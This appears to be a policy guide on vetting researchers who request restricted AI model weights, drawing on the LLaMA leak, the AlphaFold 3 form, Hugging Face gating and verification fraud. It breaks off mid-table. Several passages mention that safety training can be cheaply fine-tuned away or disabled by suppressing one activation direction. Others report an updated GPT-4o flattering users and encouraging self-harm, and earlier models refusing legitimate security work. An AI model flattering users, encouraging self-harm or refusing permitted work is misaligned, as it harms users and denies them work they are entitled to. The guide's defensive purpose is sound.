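# How to vet researchers who request restricted AI model weights

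## What must be established before someone is given restricted weights?

A large AI model is, in practical terms, a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, but the resulting file is as easy to copy as any other large file. Anyone who has it can run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves without asking the developer.

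The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of ways developers give access to their models. At the restrictive end, users send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Some developers also let users fine-tune the model there, which means training it further on their own data. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and a few add the training data and code. Restricted weights fall between hosted fine-tuning and free download. A developer or platform (the host) keeps the file and gives copies only to people it has approved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, lists "controlled download for approved users" among the options for models too risky to publish outright.

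### Why some researchers and not everyone

Some research requires the weights themselves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute in London, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and sometimes fine-tuning. White-box access covers the weights and the internal values the model computes as it runs. A researcher limited to queries can try only so many inputs and may be wrong about what caused an answer.

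*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the developer Thinking Machines, gives two examples of things researchers could learn only because they had open weights to study. They found that suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals, and that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer.

The same access lets a user remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, estimate that the best defenses withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining when outsiders test them. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker a few minutes and cost tens of dollars. A host should therefore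 assume that anyone who receives the weights can remove the safeguards.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company first gave access to selected security partners, who tested the model in controlled settings, and later released the weights publicly. Vetting researchers for restricted weights is a heavier decision, because it determines who ever gets a copy rather than who gets access first.

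### Why a download needs more care than hosted access

A host that runs a model itself can monitor its use, limit the volume of requests, investigate abuse, repair safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain point out that it can do none of this for a copy someone has downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month. It could have stopped distributing them, but people could still have used and shared the copies they had.

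People can misuse hosted access too. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have queried OpenAI's models on a large scale to train its own on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Customers can also use a hosted fine-tuning service to weaken safeguards. But the host has a record of those queries and can cut the customer off, so if it approves the wrong person, it can limit the damage once it notices.

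When approved researchers can download the weights, keeping the group small gives less protection than one might expect, because a single bad approval can turn a restricted release into a public one. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by resources, from ordinary users who run ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with money and expertise comparable to the developer's own. A professional team can strip the safeguards and post the result, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) add in *Position Paper* that the copy can cross any border and remain in use indefinitely.

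### The proposal for verified downloads

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue for giving restricted weights to verified researchers. They reject the choice between open and closed models and want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Under their proposal, most models could stay open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but offers clear scientific benefit, they suggest a verified-access program that would "grant downloads only to credentialed researchers".

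Their main reason is that licenses do not prevent misuse. Meta's license for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly adapted one for the military. Özcan and colleagues would instead control who can download a model, following the example of two biomedical archives, dbGaP (a US government database of genetic and health data) and the UK Biobank. Both admit only approved researchers and hold them to security standards. The paper also recommends sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without downloading its weights. It acknowledges that all this requires money and staff, and that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of release.

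Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights from being publicly downloadable and offer vetted organizations hosted use or structured agreements, under rules set by public bodies instead of developers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered licensing the firms that receive weights. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it warned that restrictions could slow safety research and would leave the risks in place if other countries did not adopt similar ones. It concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions.

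The proposals mostly lack a vetting procedure. Özcan and colleagues do not define a credential or say who would check it. Thinking Machines wants white-box access for "vetted safety researchers" but says it will provide its access criteria later.

### Five separate facts

"Credentialed researcher" packs several claims into two words, and a host has to pull them apart:

1. The requester is a real, particular person, and the person whose name is on the form.
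2. The requester belongs to the institution named, now and not three years ago.
3. The requester is a working researcher. Universities also employ accountants and give accounts to first-year students.
4. The project needs the weights, and hosted access would not do.
5. Someone will answer for misuse: the requester, the institution, or preferably both.

None of these guarantees another. An independent researcher may have a real name and a strong record but no institution. A professor may have all three but want the weights only out of curiosity.

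Each check a host might run helps establish only some of the five points. A passport scan helps with the first. A university email address is evidence for the second if its owner is the one using it. A list of publications supports the third if the papers really are the requester's. A university official's signature can support the second and the fifth. Unlike the others, the fourth requires someone who understands the research to read the project description.

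Whether a project needs a copy of the weights depends on what it studies. Measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests requires only queries. Fine-tuning studies can often run on a hosted service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, where the provider keeps the weights and can revoke access. Research on a model's internal activity is harder to do remotely because few hosted services expose enough of that activity. A host can reduce the number of downloads, without accusing anyone of lying, by asking applicants what they would do with the weights and why they could not do it remotely.

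The fifth fact, accountability, is the easiest to document but the hardest to rely on. Tse and colleagues note that it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies open weights and uses them to cause harm. A contract can name a responsible party in advance, but enforcing it requires knowing whose copy leaked. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, hidden signatures in a model's weights or behavior, some of which can identify a single copy. An able adversary can remove them with some effort. Accountability is therefore mostly a deterrent, and it works on people who have a career, a budget or a legal address to lose.

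### Who might misuse an approval

The curious outsider is the least dangerous applicant and probably the most common. This hobbyist or student wants the model because it is restricted and exaggerates on the form. They are unlikely to own the hardware needed to run the largest models, so the direct harm is small, but they need only an internet connection to upload the weights for others. Almost any serious check will stop them from getting access.

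A fraudster who resells access will spend up to the value of the sale on a false identity. Weights are better to resell than hosted access, because the seller can sell one file many times and the buyers never deal with the host. A reseller of hosted access has to keep an account open while the host monitors it. Taking over a real researcher's account may be cheaper than inventing a researcher. Hurel and colleagues describe a theft of this type from August 2025, in which attackers stole the digital tokens of a chatbot that many firms had connected to their Salesforce systems and used them to copy customer data.

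A genuine researcher may still leak the weights, even if all five facts are true on the day of approval. The copy may end up in a shared folder, on the laptop of a student who has left, or online because the researcher believes that weights should be public. Hurel and colleagues, writing about outside evaluators of closed models, distinguish deliberate exploitation from unintentional compromise and warn about access that outlasts its authorized period. Meta's LLaMA reached the public in 2023 after the company had shared it with approved researchers. Better identity checks do not prevent this kind of leak, but rules on storage and on who else may access the file might.

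The hardest applicant to screen out is a state-backed one with a real post. The name, job and publications are genuine, and the project may be too. The form omits the second recipient who will get a copy and has the computing power to retrain and run even the largest models. Hurel and colleagues cite US charges of economic espionage in 2025 against a former Google employee, who allegedly took information about the company's AI data centers. That person had the strongest proof of affiliation, a job at the company itself.

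### Two ways to be wrong

A host makes a false acceptance when it approves a requester it should have refused, and a false rejection when it refuses one it should have approved. Stricter requirements reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, because many honest and dishonest applications look alike. A new doctoral student with no papers and a private email address looks like an impostor, while a careful impostor looks like a mid-career professor. Any standard the host sets will therefore produce some errors of both kinds.

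In a hypothetical example, a host receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them dishonest. A moderate bar stops 18 of the 20 but also turns away 5% of the honest requesters, or 49 people. A stricter bar stops 19 but turns away 15%, or 147 people, so the host rejects 98 more honest requesters to stop one more dishonest one. The host can avoid this tradeoff only with better evidence, which honest requesters can supply easily and dishonest ones cannot. This usually takes time or money.

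Kembery and colleagues describe the harms of access that is too lax or too strict, though not in these terms. Lax access lets unsafe models spread beyond recall and makes it harder for decision-makers to see who is using them. Strict access prevents useful applications, concentrates power over AI and delays safety research, perhaps when that research matters most. If the host wrongly refuses a download, it can reconsider or offer hosted access in the meantime, but it cannot take back a copy it wrongly released.

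The risk of a leak grows with the number of people approved. If each approved requester has an independent chance *p* of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of *n* requesters leaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, that is about 10% for 100 approvals and 63% for 1,000. No plausible vetting brings *p* to zero, because even an honest researcher's laptop can be stolen. A host that expects to approve thousands of people should plan for a leak, and should not release a model this way if one leak would be catastrophic.

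Restricting a model's weights also protects very little once anyone can download an equally capable model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that freely downloadable models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. A vetting process that takes half a year could therefore use up most of the time in which approval is worth having, which would in effect be a refusal.

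## How do hosts check requesters today?

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Google DeepMind releases its weights to academic researchers within days of a request. The request form is public, so anyone can see what Google asks before it sends out weights it cannot take back.

### The AlphaFold 3 form

Google DeepMind's request form for the *AlphaFold 3* weights first asks for the applicant's organizational email address. According to Boston University's instructions for its own researchers, the download link arrives at this address. The applicant must therefore be able to read mail there, which is some evidence of a current tie to the institution, and the best the form collects.

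The applicant also gives a Google account, which they use to log in for the download. Boston University staff who use Outlook have to enter a Gmail address, because Google rejects the request if they repeat their university address. Anyone can open a Gmail account in minutes, so the account provides almost no evidence of who the applicant is.

Google then asks for the applicant's full name and country of residence but requires no document to support either. The remaining fields on the page are for the institution's name, country and public website, or a LinkedIn page or official company listing if it has no website. A reviewer can use these details to check that the institution exists and looks non-commercial, but an impostor can copy the name, country and website address from a real university's home page.

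The only question on the second page is whether the applicant will share the weights with colleagues at the same organization, for example on a computing cluster. Boston University tells its researchers to answer no, because it has each of them request their own copy.

Google does not ask what applicants want to study, what they have published or who supervises them, so a first-year student and a professor at the same university would give much the same answers. Nobody signs on the university's behalf, and nothing confirms that applicants are who they say they are. Google aims to respond within two to three business days, and Boston University reports waits of a few hours to a few days, which leaves little time to telephone a department. Approval is at Google's "sole discretion", and Boston University warns its researchers that its staff cannot intervene if Google refuses.

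The form makes more sense as a way to screen out commercial users than as a security check. Google's terms limit the weights to non-commercial work and forbid using the model's output to train similar models or sharing the weights outside the recipient's organization. A university email address helps a lot in distinguishing university researchers from drug company employees, but a host worried about deliberate misuse would need to ask for more.

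Google puts more effort into tracing copies. Each file contains a unique identifier tied to one form submission. Google may keep the form and time-stamped download records for a long time, and deleting the Google account does not delete them. If a copy appears online with its identifier intact, Google can look up the submission it came from. Two people might be able to find the identifier by comparing their copies.

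Even an intact identifier shows only who filled in the form, and the leaker could be a colleague or a thief. On a shared cluster, hundreds of people could share one identifier. Boston University requires each person to have their own copy, which narrows the search but puts many more copies on its system. Each copy is a single file of about one gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick.

### The LLaMA leak

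In February 2023, Meta let researchers request the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, and said it would grant access case by case. About a week later, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies soon spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. A Meta spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

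In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered hosted access or a sandbox instead. The number of approved researchers matters most for judging the vetting, because a leak is roughly what one would expect with several thousand recipients even if the process was careful, whereas a leak among 50 suggests a low standard or bad luck.

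Meta's individual approval process did not keep a popular file private for even two weeks. It is not publicly known how the person who posted the link got the file, so the leak does not show that Meta approved the wrong person. The source could have been an impostor, a careless laboratory or an approved researcher who leaked it deliberately, and better identity checks would have helped only against an impostor. The leak is therefore weak evidence either that vetting is useless or that stricter vetting would have worked.

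Meta ended up with the drawbacks of both open and closed release. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the company's model was still relatively closed to the general public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it.

### Hugging Face's gate

Developers who do not want to build their own request system can use Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a model's author can turn on access requests, which require users to share their username and email address with the author before they can download the files. By default, the site approves each request automatically, so anyone who agrees to share these details gets access.

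On Hugging Face, an author who wants to choose among requesters has to switch to manual approval. The author can also add fields to the request form, such as text boxes, a country menu or a checkbox for accepting a license. Hugging Face's sample form has fields for a company, a country, the intended use and a promise to use the model non-commercially. Hugging Face describes no check of its own on the answers, so the author has to verify details such as the company. Authors can also block users in the European Union, whom the site identifies by IP address, but users can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

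On Hugging Face, a model's author alone decides who gets access. Some authors collect applications elsewhere and use a script to send their approvals to Hugging Face. When Meta first released Llama 2, it required people to request access through its own website. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, never to a whole organization, which at least ties each download to an account. Authors can block someone they have already approved, at any time and without notice, but this only prevents further downloads.

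Refused users may learn very little about why they were refused, and an honest requester who made a mistake on the form cannot correct it without knowing what it was. Hugging Face does not let refused users request the same model again, and model authors can attach a reason of at most 200 characters. A Stanford laboratory gates several medical models and asks applicants for proof of ethics training. In a forum post, *Gated Models*, it complained that the people it refused could not see the reason even when it gave one. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart, an applicant to a gated Meta model, gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology and had to ask publicly whether more information would help.

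### Matching the checks to the risk

Google asks every AlphaFold 3 applicant the same questions, and Hugging Face lets each model's author set their own standard. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a more systematic approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They sort biological AI models into four risk levels. The requirements for access depend on the level and on whether the user wants the full model or only hosted access.

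| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
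| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Requests for hosted access only have to meet the requirements one level lower, because the host keeps control of the model. Google already lets any user run the hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but only people with a non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

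For the weights of a level 2 model, Carter and Butchello suggest automatically checking the requester's email address or phone number, and also checking their affiliation. Requesters can support their affiliation with an institutional address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. A reviewer who has not heard of the institution can consult its website or other public material. Google asks roughly the same of AlphaFold 3 applicants.

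At level 3, the host should verify the requester's identity more firmly, through a phone or video call or a government document. It should also look for evidence that the requester belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference participation, an employer with a relevant mission, or a record with ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a persistent number. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, the host should check that the requester has completed it.

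At Level 4, the host also checks the project itself. It can ask for grant documents or proof that the institution supports or oversees the work, or contact someone else at the institution who knows about the plans. The last check takes little effort and is hard to pass with fake paperwork alone, provided the host finds the colleague's contact details independently of the applicant.

Neither the AlphaFold 3 form nor a basic Hugging Face gate includes questions about the project. Under the level 4 standard, hosts check whether a project needs the tool, but not whether it needs a copy of the weights. A host that followed the list literally could therefore approve a download when hosted access would be enough.

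Carter and Butchello present the checks as guidance, and many are alternatives. A reviewer can accept a reasonable explanation where other evidence is missing. This flexibility is partly deliberate, since they warn that strict criteria favor well-funded, established institutions. The flexibility also means two hosts could follow the framework and reach different decisions about the same person.

Even level 4 is less strict than what some companies already do. Before filling an order that resembles a pathogen or toxin, firms that make DNA to order often require proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. The difference is defensible because these firms ship physical material, while a model produces only designs. But model weights can be shared online, unlike physical material. A state-backed applicant with a real position and grant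 and a helpful colleague would pass every check on NTI's list.

The framework also covers what recipients may do with their copies. The license for a level 2 model should let them share it only with other identifiable, legitimate users, which in effect makes each recipient responsible for vetting the next one. Licenses for level 3 and 4 models should forbid sharing. For these levels, Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature instead of a click on "I agree", or using a sandbox that prevents downloads.

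### What vetting costs the host

To prepare the framework, Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organizations that had restricted access to biological data or models, or had considered it. The smaller organizations found restricting access expensive. One international organization has a tool that disguises the sequences of toxins and pathogens to test whether DNA companies' screening still catches them. The organization had already spent staff time planning how to share the tool, and it expected to spend more verifying each user and to pay legal fees for data-use agreements and export-control questions.

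A small foundation that shares biological datasets has so far avoided formal verification by dealing mostly with people it already knows. It spent significant time and legal fees on its licensing strategy because no single license suited everyone who contributed data. It also pays ongoing hosting fees.

The US national laboratories in the study had few such problems because they already employ lawyers and contract staff and have procedures for checking collaborators. One laboratory built a detailed simulation of epidemics in the United States and does not release it. When a federal agency wants a result, the laboratory's staff run the scenario and brief the agency. Outsiders never receive a copy that could leak, but the computing required limits how often anyone can use the model, and few journals will publish results from a model that other scientists cannot examine.

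Carter and Butchello don't report what the checks cost or how many hours each request takes, so a host cannot budget from these cases. They do suggest that institutions with little money or high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even the simple registration that level 2 requires, and that the checks at levels 3 and 4 would need continuing support. If a university laboratory releases one model and then loses the postdoc who read the applications, it may end up approving everyone or no one.

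### Hosted programs that ask for more

Some of the most demanding vetting today is for models whose weights never leave the developer. One example is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that GPT-5.3-Codex could strengthen computer security but also brought new risks. The pilot included an invitation-only program that gave organizations more capable or more permissive models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April, OpenAI began offering a more permissive model to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Some of its partners had found that earlier models refused legitimate security work.

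The program is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals who want Blue access must have a paid account, pass an identity check, and have a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account or for the account's owner to sell the login. OpenAI removes access if the user no longer has a qualifying key.

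OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate process for organizations. Applicants fill out an intake form and, if OpenAI requests it, complete a "Know Your Business" check, in which the identity-verification firm Persona establishes that the company is real. OpenAI then assesses eligibility and suitability itself. It can reject an applicant that has proved its identity, because it also weighs risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

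OpenAI's biology program puts more of the burden on the institution. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a verifiable identity and affiliation and the authority to apply for the organization. The research must fit the institution's mission. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees use of the program. The organization must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours, and it must generally cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms.

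These programs require much more than the AlphaFold 3 form, although OpenAI would lose much less from a bad approval than Google would. OpenAI's automated safeguards still block some requests in the cyber program after approval. A host that releases weights could adopt the institutional commitments almost unchanged, since a named overseer and a 24-hour reporting rule make as much sense for a downloaded file as for an account. The security key would be less useful because it could protect the login used for the download, but not the copy on the researcher's disk.

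Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and can also ask users for an identity document and a selfie. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user wrote that Persona had accepted their documents but OpenAI had still refused them. Another, who couldn't get OpenAI's verification to work, said that Anthropic's program had approved them. These are users' own accounts and may be incomplete, but they fit how the programs work, since each company sets its own standard and an applicant who fails at one can try another. If two hosts held copies of the same restricted weights, the weights would be only as well protected as they were at the more lenient host.

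### Withdrawing an approval

Two cases in 2026 show that developers can end hosted access quickly but don't always have the final word on who qualifies for it. In June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic had taken two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them. Anthropic was complying with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved.

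The other episode began with OpenAI's own mistake. On August 19, 2026, people who had passed verification for Daybreak Blue found that they had lost access. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several wrote that their status had gone back to "Start verification" without warning. OpenAI replied there that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. OpenAI now says on its help page that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologizes for the error and does not accuse these users of misconduct.

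Regaining access was harder. Users in the thread reported that verification failed repeatedly and that the system locked them out after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one person wrote that they had had access for more than a month, reapplied as instructed and then learned they were ineligible. They said support staff told them it was not possible to restore the earlier approval or change the new result. This is consistent with OpenAI's published policy. The company reviews new applications under its current rules, does not guarantee approval, and does not let support staff override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

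OpenAI does not say what the fault was, or whether it had let in people who should have failed the check. The company could close the affected accounts and make their owners start again, although doing so meant shutting out some people who had apparently done nothing wrong. A host that discovered a similar fault after releasing weights could only ask the recipients to delete their copies.

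## What does an institutional email address prove?

A host can check where an applicant works or studies by emailing a link or a code to the address on the form. Google uses an emailed link for AlphaFold 3, as do many conferences and student-discount programs. Clicking the link or entering the code shows that whoever filled in the form can read mail at that address on that day. The host can then look up who owns the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

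The check takes seconds, costs almost nothing and stops people who simply made up an affiliation. It leaves a good deal open:

- What the person does there, since not everyone with an address is a researcher.
- Whether they are still there. Some schools let alumni keep their addresses.
- Whether the account is theirs. They may have stolen, bought or borrowed it.
- Whether the domain belongs to a working research institution. A domain can outlive the college that registered it.

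### The trade in university accounts

People have sold university accounts for years. *Stolen Email Accounts of World's Top Universities*, a report from the early to mid-2010s by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 99 listings on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The accounts came from ten countries and 42 universities, including MIT, Stanford and ETH Zürich, and cost between $0.16 and $390.80. Sellers advertised them for student discounts, library databases and software developer programs. The most popular type had sold at least 569 times.

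The researchers bought one made-to-order address and could send mail from it four hours later. They had only the sellers' word that the other listed accounts worked.

In 2017, C4ISRNET reported a much larger count by the security firm ID Agent. The firm had found 13,930,176 email addresses and passwords from US universities on criminal websites over eight years, 79% of them in the final 12 months. The total included alumni accounts, addresses that criminals had invented and addresses at domains that resembled a university's. One hacker told the researchers that most sellers create addresses instead of stealing them. The total doesn't show how many of the passwords still opened a mailbox, and a security firm has an interest in reporting a large number.

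Universities may also sell email addresses themselves. A commenter on Retraction Watch, a site that covers scientific misconduct, pointed to a 2022 post by Nick Wise about universities that sold blocks of addresses to outsiders. Companies that produce fake research papers then used the addresses. Theft detection would not catch this, because the university issued the accounts on purpose.

These reports are too old, and their counts too rough, for a host to estimate what share of its applicants might be using a bought account. They are better evidence of price. Even the most expensive account on Taobao cost less than $400, which would not deter someone planning to resell restricted weights.

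### Why GitHub asks for more

Companies that offer student discounts have had to deal with this fraud at scale. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers students a package of tools that it valued at over $12,000 per person in 2019 and has called "an attractive target for bad actors". The State University of New York's briefing *Application, Enrollment, Financial Aid, and Service/Digital Resource Fraud* (2025) says that Google and Microsoft had to limit storage because fake student accounts were hoarding it.

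GitHub accepts a school address as sufficient proof only if it has confirmed that the domain belongs to a qualifying school and the school gives addresses exclusively to current students. If applicants or alumni can have one too, GitHub asks for other evidence, such as a dated student card or a transcript. It also monitors the use of each school's domain for signs of compromise. GitHub's current rules single out schools that issue addresses before students have paid to enroll, and prohibit using the same address for a second account.

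GitHub is therefore judging the school's email policy as well as the student's address. An organization that hosts model weights could do the same, but it would have to learn the policy of every university its applicants name and keep the list current. Unlike GitHub, a host with 300 applicants from 200 universities doesn't see enough people from each school to notice when something changes.

Asking for documents when applicants lack a trusted email address slows honest people down. GitHub said that it could approve a student with a trusted address in a few minutes but aimed for two weeks when it had to read documents. In 2019, one student complained of a third rejection and said that Indian schools did not issue the addresses GitHub wanted.

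### Fake students in California

GitHub does not accept a letter of admission, because it does not show that the person enrolled. Recent figures from California's 116 community colleges, which are public two-year colleges with no application fee, show how much applying can differ from enrolling. Fraudsters apply under false or stolen names, mostly to collect financial aid. The college system confirmed that 31.4% of applications in 2024 were fraudulent, according to ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* (2026).

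Submitting a fraudulent college application does not by itself give the applicant an institutional email address. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Fraud Prevention* distinguishes application fraud from enrollment fraud, which can happen only after a college has accepted the application, and from financial aid fraud, which requires enrollment. Lurye (2025), in *California woman enrolled in college by scammers using AI to collect $9,000*, reported an Associated Press analysis of the colleges' records for 2024. The colleges had reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrollments, so more than four in five of the applications did not lead to a suspected enrollment.

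Neither figure measures how many email accounts the fraudsters obtained, which depends on when each college issues them. According to The Guardsman's *Surge of Fake Applications Creates Headache for Community Colleges*, community colleges grant an address when someone applies, while four-year schools wait until the student pays and registers. Career Education Review quotes the North Carolina community college system as saying that its fake applicants mainly wanted .edu addresses. Other fraudsters want more than an address, but Fortune (2025) reported that an address is sometimes all they get, and that it still helps them pass as students.

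In early 2024 the California system added identity proofing, which requires applicants to show valid identification. The Chancellor's Office says this halved the number of confirmed fraudulent applications in the first two weeks.

The improvement seen over those two weeks did not last. The Chancellor's Office suspected about 25% of applicants of fraud in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025, according to LAist's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026). One likely reason is that the identity check was optional for most applicants. CalMatters (2025) reported that this was still the case in May 2025, when the system's board voted to require the check of everyone. A year later, only about half of students were completing it, and the system planned to make it mandatory from July 1, 2026.

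Fraud did fall before that date. Colleges reported losing just under $1.5 million in federal aid in spring 2026, compared with nearly $5.6 million in the first three months of 2025. In the Sacramento area, the district suspected 64% of its applications in early 2025 and about 12% a year later. The colleges had also improved their filters and bought detection software, so the identity check cannot explain the whole decline. But the problem is not over. O'Connor and McWhinney (2026), in *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction*, reported in November that a suspected ring had led one district to move some online classes in person.

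All these numbers describe fraud that colleges noticed or suspected. As LAist points out, a college can't count the scammers who fool it completely. A host should not expect 31% of its own applicants to be frauds, since the people targeting California want financial aid and most would have no use for a protein model. But the case gives a host good reason not to treat ".edu" as a credential, because some of these addresses belong to people whom nobody at the college has met and who may be using someone else's name.

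### Fake reviewers at AI conferences

The closest parallel to a request for weights is an application to review papers for an AI conference. These conferences need thousands of reviewers, and many recruit them through online forms that ask for an affiliation, past publications and an email address. A host of restricted weights would probably ask for much the same. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of some of these reviewers by staff at OpenReview, the nonprofit platform that runs reviewing for most of the top AI conferences.

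The staff found 94 profiles with fake identities in investigations between February and April 2024 and in April 2025. Dishonest researchers had signed up under other researchers' names, using those people's jobs and publications, and then tried to get assigned to review their own papers. Some ran several false profiles, and others traded favorable reviews with a partner.

All 94 had passed the email check, in which OpenReview sent each address a link and someone clicked it. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities, and two were at .edu domains of institutions that no longer existed. In many cases, the impostor exploited email aliases, extra addresses that many universities let members and visitors create for themselves. The alias resembled the name of a real person at the university, so the email domain also matched the claimed employer, which is the obvious next thing to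 check.

Conference organizers also check that a volunteer reviewer is senior enough or has published enough. This did not help, because the record they checked was real but belonged to someone else. A host that checks an applicant's email address and then looks up their publications has not established that both belong to the same person.

It is uncertain how common this is. In *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (Retraction Watch, 2025), Shah estimates from his experience with AI conferences that perhaps one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake. At that rate, a host with 1,000 applicants would have about five impostors. But reviewers and requesters have different motives, and the investigators looked for one kind of fraud. Shah also said that OpenReview blocked all 94 before they did real damage. A host would have to catch an impostor before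 the download, whereas a conference can discard a review after it is submitted.

Shah and colleagues want platforms to tie new profiles to the person's published work. The simplest way is to check that the earlier papers came from the same email address or account. They also suggest a login through a researcher identifier such as ORCID, and having established researchers vouch for people with no history on the platform. They recommend that platforms look more closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline, search for duplicate profiles, and recheck approved reviewers each year, since an undetected impostor would otherwise be invited back each time. The preprint server arXiv has since stopped accepting an institutional email address alone from new authors.

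Shah and colleagues ask universities to monitor aliases, let outsiders confirm who owns an address, and properly investigate reports of identity theft. Confirming ownership matters most to hosts. For now, a host that doubts an address can write to the one listed on the department's website or in the applicant's recent papers and ask whether that person made the request. An impostor who controls only the address on the form will not see the message. This works well for professors but less well for doctoral students, who may not have a web page or a paper yet.

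Requiring an institutional address would also exclude honest researchers. Shah and colleagues write that a surprising number of suitable reviewers do not have one, and that others strongly prefer not to use theirs. There is no agreed list of trusted institutional domains.

### Asking the university instead

Federated login gives a host much better evidence of affiliation, because the university confirms who is logging in and what their position is. The applicant picks their university from a list on the host's website, which sends them to the university's login page. They log in there with their usual university account, so the host never sees their password. The university then sends the host a signed statement about them.

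InCommon's *Understanding the REFEDS Access Entity Categories* describes what the statement can contain. InCommon is the US federation, an association of institutions that have agreed to accept one another's logins. In the fullest version, the university sends a lasting identifier, the person's name and email address, the institution, the person's affiliation with it, and an indication of how carefully the university established their identity. A host that gives out weights needs this version, because the other two leave out the name and email address for services that do not need to know who is using them.

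An impostor can receive an emailed link at an alias that looks like someone else's name, but the university's statement should carry the name and identifier of the account's real owner. Someone who has stolen a researcher's password can still log in, unless the university requires a second factor such as a security key.

How much the statement is worth depends on how the university checked the person in the first place. REFEDS (2023), the body that sets standards for academic federations, defines three levels of identity assurance:

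| Level | What the university has checked |
|---|---|
| Low | The person stated their own identity and showed no evidence |
| Medium | A recognized identity document, or a trusted authority's written confirmation, looks genuine and appears to belong to the person |
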